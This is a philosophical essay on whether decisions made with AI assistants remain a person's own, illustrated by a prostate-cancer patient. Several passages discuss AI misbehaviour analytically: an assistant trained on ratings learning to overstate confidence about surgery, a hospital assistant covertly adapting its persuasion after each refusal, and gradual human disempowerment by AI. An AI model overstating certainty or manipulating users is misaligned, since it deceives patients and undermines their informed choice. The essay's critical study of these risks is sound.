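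The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people may lose the ability to think about important matters if they hand over too much. He relies partly on experiments by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, who had people solve a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some had software that showed which moves the rules allowed, and others did not. The people with help were faster at first, but those without it later made fewer wrong moves. Eight months afterwards, the people who had worked without help also remembered better how to solve the puzzle.

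Danaher accepts that people probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but denies that this is always a loss. For example, his bank's software sorts his spending and suggests savings. He no longer keeps track in his head, and he now saves more. For Carr's objection to hold in general, the damage would have to spread beyond the delegated task or affect an ability that people value highly for its own sake.

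The damage may be limited to the skills people stop practicing. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that training on a cognitive task mostly improves performance on that task, with little effect on broader abilities. If practice has such narrow benefits, giving it up may do only narrow harm. This is an inference from gains to losses, though, and a narrow loss can still be serious. The patient could manage if he forgot how to request a scan, but it would be worse for him to lose the habit of asking himself what he wants, because he needs that ability in nearly every vital decision.

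Danaher adds a benefit that Carr left out, which is that an assistant could take over some of the mental work of people who are short of money or time and so free them to think about other things. According to research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, such people concentrate so much on the shortage that they think less well about everything else. One study found that people short of income scored up to 15 IQ points lower on tests of fluid intelligence. If a patient is worried about losing his wages, relieving some of that load may help him more than any medical explanation.

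Danaher also tests AI assistants against Raz's conditions of autonomy. He thinks the assistants can improve people's options by filtering a list too long for anyone to read. He worries more about manipulation, because companies with commercial aims design most assistants, which can keep adjusting what they show each user. But he points out that nobody's preferences are entirely of their own making. For centuries, the Church had an enormous influence on what Europeans could choose. Today's users can at least stop using an assistant, and they can judge for themselves whether its earlier suggestions made them happy.

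That last safeguard works well for the choices Danaher mainly had in mind, such as films, meals and travel. Someone who dislikes three recommended films will ignore the fourth, but a man who regrets prostate surgery can't use what he has learned about the assistant to change that decision. Danaher also suggests avoiding an assistant if there are few options to sort through and the user strongly objects to the motives or power of the company behind it. The patient has only a few serious options, so filtering them does little for him.

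The argument from attention therefore supports delegating the work around a vital decision more than delegating the decision itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a sensible division of labour: a person sets the goal and the limits, and the AI system finds the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination but doesn't need to specify each turn. On that basis, an AI system can book the patient's scans, but when he chooses a treatment, he is still setting the goal.

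### Questions instead of advice

An assistant could help him decide on it without telling him where to go. Philosophers have proposed two quite different ways to do this. Both concern moral decisions, but they also fit the patient's choice well.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, start from Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. The AI advisor they propose would have these qualities but apply the user's own principles and values instead of a single correct morality. They argue that it would enhance people's moral autonomy by making up for the limits of human psychology. They argue that it would also help people reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their general principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. If the patient said he valued continence above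 a small gain in life expectancy, the advisor would recommend monitoring, without the fear that might distort his own reasoning.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer a system that works through dialogue. Like Socrates, it would ask people what they mean, whether their conclusions follow and whether they have the facts right, and would leave the answer to them. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI must increase people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves if it is to improve them morally more than human teaching does.

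The case for the Socratic assistant is that a decision belongs more fully to a person if their own reasoning produced it, and that good questions exercise that reasoning without replacing it. Even a recommendation that is perfectly faithful to the patient's values may leave him unable to explain it. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* (2026), an interviewee similarly complains that systems that start from users' values and offer a best course of action will not improve people's capacity to decide. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related point that AI makes it easier to act as if one had a special form of intelligence than to be truly enhanced.

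The artificial moral advisor also needs a precise account of the patient's values before it can apply them, and he may not have one. He can say that he dreads incontinence and wants to see his grandchildren grow up, but he has never had to weigh one against the other. People often find out what they value by facing the choice, so an advisor that begins with a questionnaire may treat the patient's guesses as settled values.

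A critic can answer that questions influence people too. An assistant that asks "How would you feel if the cancer spread?" pushes the patient towards surgery, and one that asks "How would you feel if you could never again leave the house without a pad?" pushes him away from it. Questions may even be harder to resist than advice, because he will think he reached the conclusion alone. This is a serious problem for any claim that a Socratic assistant is neutral, but its defenders can drop that claim. They can instead require the assistant to ask the hardest question about each option, show the patient which questions it chose, and invite him to add his own. The assistant's questions would still steer him somewhat, as a good doctor's do.

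A further objection, from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, is that somebody could use personalised AI advisors to manipulate people "under conditions of unequal power". Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his own design would rule out interference by third parties if developers honoured it. That reply depends on developers honouring the design, which patients cannot check for themselves. This limitation applies equally to assistants that ask questions and those that make recommendations.

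Some evidence from education favours the questioning approach. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class. The researchers told the tutor to guide students through each problem one step at a time without giving away the full solution. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

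Other research has found mixed effects without such a design. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (2026) reviews studies in which generative AI had small to medium positive effects on higher-order thinking, through repeated feedback and comparison of options. It also describes a randomised experiment in which students wrote essays with help from either ChatGPT or a human expert. The essays were about equally good, but the ChatGPT group planned and checked their own work much less, which the researchers called "metacognitive laziness".

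The tutor improved students' understanding of physics, but a teacher can give it the answer to a physics problem in advance, and nobody can give it the right way to weigh continence against survival. The trial therefore supports using such a tutor to teach the patient what monitoring involves, but doesn't show whether one would help him judge what he wants.

According to the Nautilus interview, nobody has developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although companies have approached Lara. General-purpose chatbots can already hold such a dialogue if a user asks for one. A patient who wants the anxiety to end may well ask for an answer instead, and a company that cares about his autonomy must decide whether to give it. Refusing outright would be paternalistic. The assistant could reasonably combine the two proposals by asking him two or three questions first and then making a recommendation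 based on his replies.

### Deciding with other people

Many objections to AI assistance assume that depending on something makes a person less free. Relational theorists of autonomy reject that assumption, and so does Prunkl. A patient who talked to nobody would probably decide worse, and he has no reason to see his wife's advice as a threat to his freedom. On the relational view, what matters is whether a relationship supports or weakens a person's capacity to decide, and the same test applies to an AI system.

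Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, proposes that AI can serve as a "care prosthesis". An artificial limb is valuable because it restores a person's ability to act, and AI should likewise help people notice and meet one another's needs. One of his examples is QT, a child-sized robot used in therapy for autistic children. The therapist scripts each session and stays in the room, and the session ends with practice between humans. Parks reports that trials at several sites found that the children made more eye contact and took more turns with human therapists after several sessions.

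*Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes how this could work in a medical decision. In an invented case, 16-year-old Alex has chronic kidney disease and must eat very little salt. He and his parent agree to the diet without raising concerns. At school, however, he feels isolated when he refuses the snacks his friends share, and he begins to hide his lapses. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but the plans do not suit the family's food, budget or schedule. The doctor does not see any of these problems.

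Chung and colleagues propose a shared assistant instead. Before an appointment, it would help Alex record what he eats and when the diet is hardest to follow. During the appointment, everyone would see the same summary, including how his blood pressure might change if he followed the diet strictly or less strictly. The doctor cares most about long-term risk, the parent about safety, and Alex about having a normal life, and the three could then discuss these differences. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the case was realistic, but nobody has yet tested whether such an assistant works. It also carries a risk for Alex, who may not want his parent to see a record of everything he eats.

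The best objection to the relational argument is that an AI system cannot meet the obligations of a relationship. The patient's wife will live with the result of his decision, and he can ask her to justify her advice. If his AI assistant misleads him, there may be nobody to explain or apologise. This objection is especially serious for relational theorists, several of whom consider answerability to others part of autonomy. Parks accepts it and holds that if people can no longer find a human who can explain or repair the harm, the system has damaged their autonomy, even if it produced better results overall.

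This limit still allows an assistant to support a patient's existing relationships. It would count against an assistant that replaced them, for example by being so willing to listen, even at two in the morning, that the patient stopped discussing his illness with his wife.

### The feeling of choice

Researchers can study such effects using self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, people do well when they satisfy three basic needs: autonomy (acting willingly and endorsing what one does), competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Someone can follow advice autonomously if they agree with it, because the theory does not treat autonomy as independence.

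In *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020), Rafael Calvo, Dorian Peters and colleagues applied the theory to AI, using a video recommendation system as their case study. They distinguished six levels at which a technology can support or frustrate these needs. A system can do well at one level and badly at another. For instance, it may be pleasant to control but take up more of someone's life than they want. The table applies these levels to the patient.

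| Level | A question about the patient |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did he choose to use the assistant, or did the hospital leave him no practical alternative? |
| Interface | Can he easily change what it shows him and how often it contacts him? |
| Task | Does he understand his test results better after using it? |
| Behaviour | Does he take part in decisions about his care more willingly and competently? |
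| Life | Does he feel more in charge of his life, or does he now check his readings all day? |
| Society | Do other patients, including those who do not use it, have better or worse choices? |

A felt sense of choice is easier to measure than authenticity, since researchers can ask people about it. But people can feel free when they are not. Wall's chooser, who did not know that only one option was available, would have reported having a choice. The framework does not rest on feelings alone, because the answers to the table's first and last questions partly depend on facts the patient may not know, such as how many urologists the hospital has dismissed. Calvo and colleagues also warned that algorithms can represent the interests of third parties and are not impartial extensions of the person using them. That is a good reason to use their framework alongside the philosophical conditions of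 autonomy.

### Who has the most to gain

AI can add most to people's freedom where they now have the least help. A wealthy patient with a urologist in the family gains little from an assistant that explains his scan, but a man who lives three hours from the nearest specialist, or cannot read the hospital's language, may otherwise be unable to ask questions about his. AI can turn speech into text for a deaf patient during an appointment, so that he can reply without relying on a relative, and it can read a consent form aloud to a blind patient as often as he likes. These uses help people act on values they already hold.

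*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reviews proposals to predict what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Annette Rid and David Wendler first suggested doing this with data on large populations, and more recent proposals would tailor the prediction to the individual. Such a system cannot help an unconscious patient make his own decisions, but it could stop doctors or relatives from imposing their preferences on him. The risk is that they would treat a prediction as his consent.

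However, access to an assistant does not guarantee understanding. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name conditions that might be responsible and decide what kind of care to seek. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

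These models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. But more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the models already had most of what they needed. Much of the problem lay in the conversations, where participants left out important symptoms and often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model gave them. An assistant that asked about the missing symptoms might have helped them far more than one that knew more medicine, which is another reason for assistants to ask questions.

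### The patient with a good assistant

Suppose the patient's assistant works as its defenders hope. When he types that he has a prostate tumour and asks what to do, it first asks what worries him most. He writes that his brother died of cancer and that he wants the tumour out. It asks whether doctors had been monitoring his brother's cancer, and he answers that nobody had known about it. He then realises that he has been treating monitoring as if it meant ignoring the disease.

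The assistant then describes surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring at equal length, giving the number of men out of 100 who have each outcome. It asks him how incontinence would affect an ordinary week. He drives a bus and cannot stop whenever he likes, so he might have to retire early. It also asks how he would sleep with a test coming up every few months. He does not know, and it suggests he talk to his wife and to a man who has been on monitoring for some years.

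He writes down what matters to him, shortens it to one page with the assistant's help, and takes it to his appointment. The urologist corrects one figure because his tumour's position makes nerve damage more likely than average. They spend the rest of the fifteen minutes on his job and his fear of waiting, which would not have come up if she had needed that time to explain what a prostate does. He chooses monitoring. The assistant books the tests and asks him each year, before booking the next ones, whether his priorities have changed.

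A different assistant could have read his records and correctly recommended monitoring within seconds. He would have had the same treatment, but if a worrying result arrived a year later, he would have had no reasons of his own to stay with it or change his mind.

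## The case that people can hold the final decision and still lose their freedom

Critics of the view that freedom means holding the final decision argue that a person can keep formal authority over a choice while someone or something else largely determines it. For example, a patient who accepts monitoring because of an on-screen recommendation can cancel it the next day, but the recommendation may still shape most of what he decides.

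On this view, a person could make the final decision and still lose their freedom in several ways. A company can control which options they see, influence them covertly, or have power over them that it never uses. Or a whole society can hand over so many tasks to AI that each person's right to refuse stops mattering.

### A menu that adjusts to the person

In 2008, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" for a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake nudges its customers towards the fruit. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that personalised software makes nudges far more powerful.

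She compares a speed hump with the directions in Google Maps. A driver can ignore either one. But a speed hump is the same for everyone, including ambulances, and does nothing more once the driver has passed it. If the driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps recalculates from the car's new position and suggests another route. Yeung describes three kinds of feedback in such systems:

- the system changes what a person sees in response to their behaviour and surroundings;
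- it sends data to its designer, who can store it and use it for something else;
- it adjusts what the person sees in light of trends across the whole population.

Suppose the prostate patient's hospital earns more from operations and has set up its assistant to increase the number performed. He reads about surgery and closes the page when he gets to incontinence. The next morning, the assistant starts with survival figures, because these persuaded men with similar reading habits. He declines again, and the assistant shows him an interview with a 64-year-old man who is glad he had the operation. Everything it shows him is true, and he can still refuse.

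The power to refuse protects him best if refusing ends the matter. Here, each refusal provides data that can improve the next attempt to persuade him, and the hospital needs him to agree only once because he cannot undo the operation.

The hospital might say that he agreed to all this in the terms of use. Facebook gave this defence after it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread between users. Yeung rejects it, citing an estimate that reading every privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year. Companies also often collect data before they know what they will use it for. She also argues that agreeing to let a company process your data is different from agreeing to be deceived. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying that it displays healthy food prominently to get people to choose it. That might remove the deception, but it would probably also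 weaken the nudge.

Whether continuous adjustment is harmful depends on who sets the system's goal and whether the person using it can see and change that goal. Few drivers feel that Google Maps makes them less free, because they chose the destination. An assistant could also help the patient by noticing that he keeps skipping the page on incontinence and bringing him back to it. A system can adapt constantly and still change few decisions, so although Yeung calls hypernudging "extraordinarily strong", only experiments can show how much AI advice changes what people decide.

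### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation, in which the influence is hidden, from persuasion and coercion. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that they will earn more commission on long summer evenings, or by offering overtime pay. She can coerce them by threatening to fire them. In each case the staff know what she is doing and can take it into account, even if coercion leaves them only one acceptable option.

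On this account, manipulation has three conditions:

- the target is unaware of the influence, or it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on;
- somebody intends it to be hidden;
- it affects how the target decides, although the target may end up making the same decision as before.

Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as fear or a cognitive bias, and often tailor the influence to one person. Susser and colleagues think tailoring makes manipulation worse but is not necessary for it. Because it is hard to prove that an influence succeeded, they recommend looking for "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people.

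An influence can be open even if people do not understand how it works. Most smokers could not name the psychological mechanism behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet, but they correctly assume that health officials want to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed the officials in the hope that smokers would drink instead, the same warning would be manipulative. By this standard, the patient needs a roughly correct idea of why the language model recommends surgery, even if he does not know how the model works. If he thinks the ranking reflects medical evidence but it reflects the hospital's income, the influence is hidden.

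Manipulation can also lead to a better decision. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that she should not drink tonight. Her friends secretly plan to put her off by posting articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. They have manipulated her, even though she is glad to stay sober and has not suffered the harm that the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires. Friends who openly waved martinis in front of her would only be tempting her.

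The taxi company Uber showed drivers maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand, which Susser and colleagues consider clearly manipulative. They find it harder to judge Uber's practice of assigning drivers a new passenger before the current trip had finished. Susser and colleagues think this puts pressure on drivers but is not obviously manipulative, because drivers can see what is happening. They say the same about messages telling a driver who wanted to stop that he was only $10 short of earning $330. But they would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed such messages to when the driver's bills were due.

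The verdict on the $330 message is debatable. A driver can read the message and still not realise that Uber uses arbitrary targets because they keep people driving. An influence can seemingly be more or less hidden, and it is unclear how much a person has to understand before it counts as open.

Unintended influence is a harder case still. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings, and frightened patients give higher ratings to confident answers. The assistant may learn to sound surer about surgery than the evidence justifies. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because nobody intended it. People expect some causes of their choices to be outside their awareness, but they do not expect anyone to interfere with their decisions on purpose.

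*Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses YouTube's decision in 2012 to design its recommendations to maximise viewing time instead of clicks, so that people would finish videos and see more advertisements. Viewing time then grew by 50% a year until 2015. The change also helped conspiracy theorists, whose videos hold attention well. Rubel and colleagues think that viewers seem to have been manipulated, even though there is no obvious manipulator.

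One way to cover such cases is to define manipulation as careless influence, so that a company manipulates people if it tries to affect their behaviour without caring whether it informs them. Another is to still require intention but hold companies responsible for effects they should have expected. Once researchers have told the developer that its assistant overstates the case for surgery, leaving it unchanged is a choice. Intention matters for deciding whom to blame, but it matters less for the patient's autonomy. If he learned where his wish for surgery came from, he could feel just as alienated from it even if nobody had meant to cause it.

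### Power that a company does not use

Even if the company behind the assistant has never tried to influence him improperly, he may still be less than fully free according to republican political theory (which is unrelated to the American party). Its best-known defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit, understands freedom as non-domination, or not living under somebody else's power. In *Just freedom*, an interview in Prospect, he says that a person under another's thumb is not free even if the other is "really nice". The classic example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases, but who still depends on the master's goodwill for everything he does.

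Rubel and colleagues give the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He always gives it, so nobody has ever interfered with her voting, but she can vote only because he is willing to let her. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, restates the republican position that any domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the importance republicans give to this idea.

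The patient depends in a similar way on a company that can change his assistant without his noticing. If the assistant is fair only because the company's current managers are decent, the patient's judgment depends on their decency. *Digital Domination* (2025) calls this kind of unfreedom new and argues that people must be able to hold algorithms and their developers accountable to be truly free. It also argues that states struggle to provide this accountability because the companies are multinational and innovate quickly. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, applies the republican idea to the chatbot Grok. People on the social network X regularly ask Grok to verify other users' claims, so whoever controls it has some power over what those people believe.

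The company is only partly like a master, because it controls an adviser and cannot forbid the patient either treatment. Its power over him depends on how much he relies on the assistant. That power is slight if he also reads leaflets and talks to a urologist, but considerable if the assistant is his only source of information.

Critics also object that the republican standard is impossible to meet. A general could always stage a coup, and a person's neighbours could always gang up on them. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free. The best reply is that those who hold power dominate others to the extent that they could use it with impunity. A surgeon who lies to a patient risks her licence and a lawsuit, and another surgeon might expose her. A company that makes its assistant slightly more favourable to surgery risks little if nobody outside can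 detect the change. On this reading, the company could keep updating its models without dominating anyone if outsiders could discover a harmful change and make the company answer for it.

### People judged by systems they could not endorse

Rubel and colleagues are also concerned with people who never hold the final decision because somebody else decides about them. They propose a Reasonable Endorsement Test, under which an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. Reasonable people do not have to like the result. A teacher can endorse a system that identifies bad teachers, even though it might one day identify her. Whether she can endorse a particular system depends on four things:

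- **Reliability:** whether it measures accurately and consistently.
- **Responsibility:** whether it judges people on matters they can fairly be held responsible for.
- **Stakes:** how much they could lose.
- **Relative burden:** whether it burdens some groups more, either arbitrarily or by adding to a disadvantage they already have.

They apply the test to American school systems that rated teachers partly by changes in their pupils' test scores. In Washington, DC, Alyson Perschke did so well when evaluators watched her teach that they asked to film her as an example to others. That year, her pupils' scores pulled her overall rating down to average. Houston's school system used similar scores as the sole basis for dismissing teachers. It refused to correct errors in the data because that would have meant rerunning the whole analysis and changing other teachers' results. Officials were in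 charge in both cities, but their authority did not protect the teachers.

Rubel and colleagues think freedom requires more than Pettit's non-domination. A voter who uses a wheelchair is not free to vote at a polling station that has only stairs, even if nobody is trying to stop them. People also need values and choices that are authentically their own. One Uber driver made 94 trips in about three days to reach a "platinum" level that would bring him higher fares. Nobody ordered him to do this, but Rubel and colleagues argue that Uber designed the scheme to put drivers in a state in which they overwork.

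Rubel and colleagues avoid basing their argument on manipulation, because philosophers disagree about what it is and some of the worst cases involve no deception. The Houston teachers knew that they could lose their jobs because of the scores. They did not know enough about the method to defend themselves to future employers or to campaign against it, so they had to sue. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was an objectionable restriction of the teachers' freedom.

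They reach a different conclusion about Eric Loomis, the offender in the Wisconsin case about risk scores. The software, COMPAS, was accurate in about 68% of cases and counted factors for which defendants are not responsible. But they doubt that it unjustly restricted his freedom, partly because he would probably have received the same sentence without it. This reason fits poorly with republicanism, which does not excuse arbitrary power just because it made no difference in a particular case. A better reason is the court's observation that most of the information used was either static or under Loomis's control.

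### Many reasonable steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose most of its influence without any AI system or company setting out to take it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well today both because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so most companies need people as both employees and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators some reason to educate their subjects.

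If AI systems do almost all work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people in this way. People's deliberate control over institutions then weakens too. A strike achieves nothing if the employer can replace the strikers, and people without wages have little to spend. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. These changes reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

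Competition is enough to drive this loss of freedom. A company that has a human check every decision will be slower than rivals that don't, and may eventually lose its customers to them. People also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace.

In a hypothetical hospital, a good AI assistant reduces the need for urologists. Each patient who uses the assistant understands it, has a real alternative and can stop at any time. Ten years later, the hospital has two urologists instead of twelve, young doctors avoid the specialty, and patients who want to see a human wait eight months. Each patient delegated freely at the time, but together their choices removed the alternative that free delegation requires. Someone who checks each delegation separately can therefore miss the loss.

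Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between absolute and relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems can outbid them. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy and culture are going. They compare this to the situation of some Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now create more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet remain marginal in the states where they live. Someone in that position could make every final decision in their private life and still have almost no influence over which choices are open to them.

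The larger scenario, gradual disempowerment, is speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This could be a weakness, since that loss of power might damage the institutions that AI development depends on. People who are no longer economically useful might also keep their political power. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but can still vote a government out. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that depend on everybody else's work, as every state so far has. The urology example needs much weaker assumptions, because ordinary cost-cutting would be enough to bring it about.

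### The objection that everyone is influenced

The main objection is that nobody has ever made a choice free of influence. The patient's parents taught him what courage is, and perhaps that men do not complain about their health, long before he could object. His surgeon decides which facts to mention in a fifteen-minute appointment. A cancer survivor's memoir may have frightened him. Vance Packard accused advertisers of exploiting people's hidden weaknesses as early as 1957. Some of these influences go deeper than anything an assistant does, and some come from people with selfish motives.

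Yet most people would say he is free. If influence of this kind destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. People also limit each other's options all the time without wronging anyone. In an example Yeung cites, somebody takes the last seat at a bar, and the next customer has to stand or go elsewhere. So anyone who thinks AI threatens the patient's freedom has to say what is special about its influence and why that matters for self-government. If the same is true of his parents' influence, it seems inconsistent to object only to the AI.

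Susser and colleagues agree that social conditions always shape people's choices, but they reply that online manipulators target particular individuals and that it is easy to see who benefits, whereas a general prejudice against women engineers has no clear beneficiary. This is only partly convincing, because a mother who talks her daughter out of engineering also targets one person, whose weaknesses she knows very well.

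Scale is the most obvious candidate, but it does not show that any one person is less free. Yeung notes that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people. However, the patient's choice does not become less his own because a million other men got the same advice. If it did, the most widely read medical textbook would be the greatest threat to freedom. Scale does increase the total harm and make it more profitable to refine an influence, which is a good reason for regulators to pay attention to AI.

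**Personalisation** is not new either. The patient's wife knows his fears better than any software does, and he would want his doctor's advice to suit him. But he knows his wife, and can often tell when she is trying to get her way. He doesn't know an AI company that well. Personalisation seems harmless when the influence is open, but it can also hide the influence from everybody else, which seems more dangerous. Journalists and competitors can challenge a misleading billboard because they can see it, but they may never see a message that software wrote for one man.

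Opacity comes closer to threatening people's freedom, but only when it hides the AI assistant's purpose. A patient has a fair idea of what surgeons, parents and advertisers want and can allow for it, even though he can't see inside a surgeon's head and she may not know her own biases. With an assistant, he may not know whether he is reading medical advice, a sales pitch or a by-product of training. This bears on self-government because he can't correct for a motive he doesn't suspect. It is also a reason to reveal the assistant's purpose, which would help him more than publishing its code.

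**A common source** of advice for millions of people makes mistakes harder to correct. If one surgeon is biased, the patient can ask another, whose biases are probably different. But if his surgeon, his brother-in-law and an online support group all consulted the same model, he may think he has three opinions when he has one. Competing assistants reduce this problem only if they make different mistakes. I think this is the most underrated of the five candidates, because it can weaken second opinions, the usual remedy for the other four.

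The legal scholar Ryan Calo worries about **commercial interest**. He argues that influence should cause concern when the influencer's interests diverge from those of the person being influenced. Susser and colleagues reply that the martini drinker's friends had no such interest and still manipulated her. Many surgeons also earn money by operating, but a patient who knows this can allow for it, and professional rules limit what a surgeon may do for money. Commercial interest therefore matters mainly as a clue to an assistant's real purpose, and as a reason to expect its owner to keep trying to influence users.

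None of these features is unique to AI, but contrary to the objection, they don't have to be. Many people have long regarded a state that controls every school and newspaper as a threat to freedom. AI influence can be objectionable if it is more like that state's influence than like a parent's or a doctor's. An assistant with a hidden purpose, few independent rivals and an owner who answers to nobody would be like that state in important ways. An assistant that states its purpose and competes with other sources of advice is more like a good reference book.

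### Whether anyone has to mean harm

| Mechanism | Whose involvement it requires | Whether they must mean harm |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the menu | Someone who sets the system's goal | No, because a badly chosen goal can have the same effect |
| Manipulation, as Susser and colleagues define it | Someone who intends a hidden influence | No, because they may believe that they are helping |
| Domination | Someone with unchecked power | No, because they may never use it |
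| Gradual loss | Many people and organisations acting separately | No, and nobody has to intend the result |

The four mechanisms can all operate without a bad actor, though a bad actor would make the first three worse. Google's manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model to cause harm, so it covers only a small part of the problem.

Manipulation involves an identifiable person or company that others can expose, sue or fine. Domination also involves an identifiable company, but punishing it makes little sense if it has done nothing wrong, so the remedy is to limit its power in advance. When people lose their freedom gradually, there may be nobody to hold responsible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. A hospital that kept all twelve urologists on principle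 might lose money to one that did not, so the hospitals would need a common rule or public funding. Even that would address only one specialty. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process across a whole society.

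## When a decision made with AI is still the person's own

Two people could agree on every fact about the prostate patient and still disagree about whether having the final decision made his choice free, because they have different views of what makes a choice a person's own. Buss and Westlund (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Autonomy*, explain why this is hard to settle. Everyone is influenced, but some influences leave a person like a political leader who has the title but no real power. Philosophers agree that brainwashing is such an influence, but disagree about what is wrong with it.

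Four tests apply the main accounts of autonomy to a decision made with AI:

- **Control:** could the person have refused or changed it?
- **Endorsement:** would they stand by it after learning how the AI system shaped it?
- **Counterfactual:** would they have chosen otherwise if the system had argued equally well for the other option? (Here a "yes" counts against the decision.)
- **Answerability:** can they defend it with reasons they understand?

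### Where the tests come from

The control test comes from the idea that autonomy is authority over one's own choices. Andrea Westlund argues in *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* that this authority depends partly on other people recognising it. If the patient declines surgery but the hospital's software lists him as "undecided" and prompts him again next week, nobody has treated his answer as a refusal. So it matters whether his refusal takes effect, as well as whether he can enter one. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) adds that having the final choice about using an AI system's product does not give someone control over what the product does. The patient might be free to accept or reject a monitoring plan but unable to change the threshold that triggers an operation.

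A stricter version of the test draws on "reasons-responsive" accounts, which hold that people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons. On this version, the patient has control only if he would have refused if there had been good reason to. If the position of his tumour makes nerve damage likely and the assistant doesn't mention this, he can cancel the operation but has no way of knowing that he should.

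Buss and Westlund doubt that ignorance stops a decision from being the person's own. Othello kills Desdemona because of a false belief, and he is still the author of what he does. But he holds that belief because Iago deceived him. Othello is responsible for the murder, yet it would be odd to say that Iago did not interfere with his judgment. So a person can apparently be accountable for a decision that someone else has corrupted.

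The endorsement test comes from Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman. One worry about it is that whoever shaped a person's desire may also have shaped their approval of it. Telling the person how the AI system shaped the decision partly addresses this worry. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) raises a harder case, in which an assistant uses someone's past behaviour to predict what they will do and gives them the plan. The person might endorse the plan completely, even knowing where it came from, but it is still unclear whether it would be fully their own, since they would not have worked it out themselves.

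The counterfactual test fits accounts that define self-government as the capacity to evaluate one's motives by one's own reasoning and adjust them. If the patient's reasoning produced his choice, it should not matter much which option the assistant argued for. If he would have chosen differently had the assistant recommended the other option, then the recommendation determined his choice.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, uses the term "sourcehood" for how far a user is the ultimate source of their own actions. In some of its tests, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. In early trials, models consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers made the tests harder by adding arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress.

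### Westlund on answerability

Westlund developed the idea behind the fourth test. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), she writes that autonomous people expect themselves to respond to legitimate requests for justification. A deeply deferential person may be able to construct arguments and meet objections, but she has no sense that she owes an answer, because she hears each challenge as addressed through her to someone else. If the patient's wife asks why he wants surgery and he tells her to ask the assistant, he is deferring in this way.

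Westlund holds that people can be autonomous even if they turn out to be unable to defend a commitment, as long as they are open to that possibility. The patient therefore doesn't have to win an argument with a urologist. Having a good argument isn't enough either, which matters more now that an assistant can write him a fluent defence of either treatment. To be answerable for his choice, he has to treat questions about it as his to answer and understand the answers he gives.

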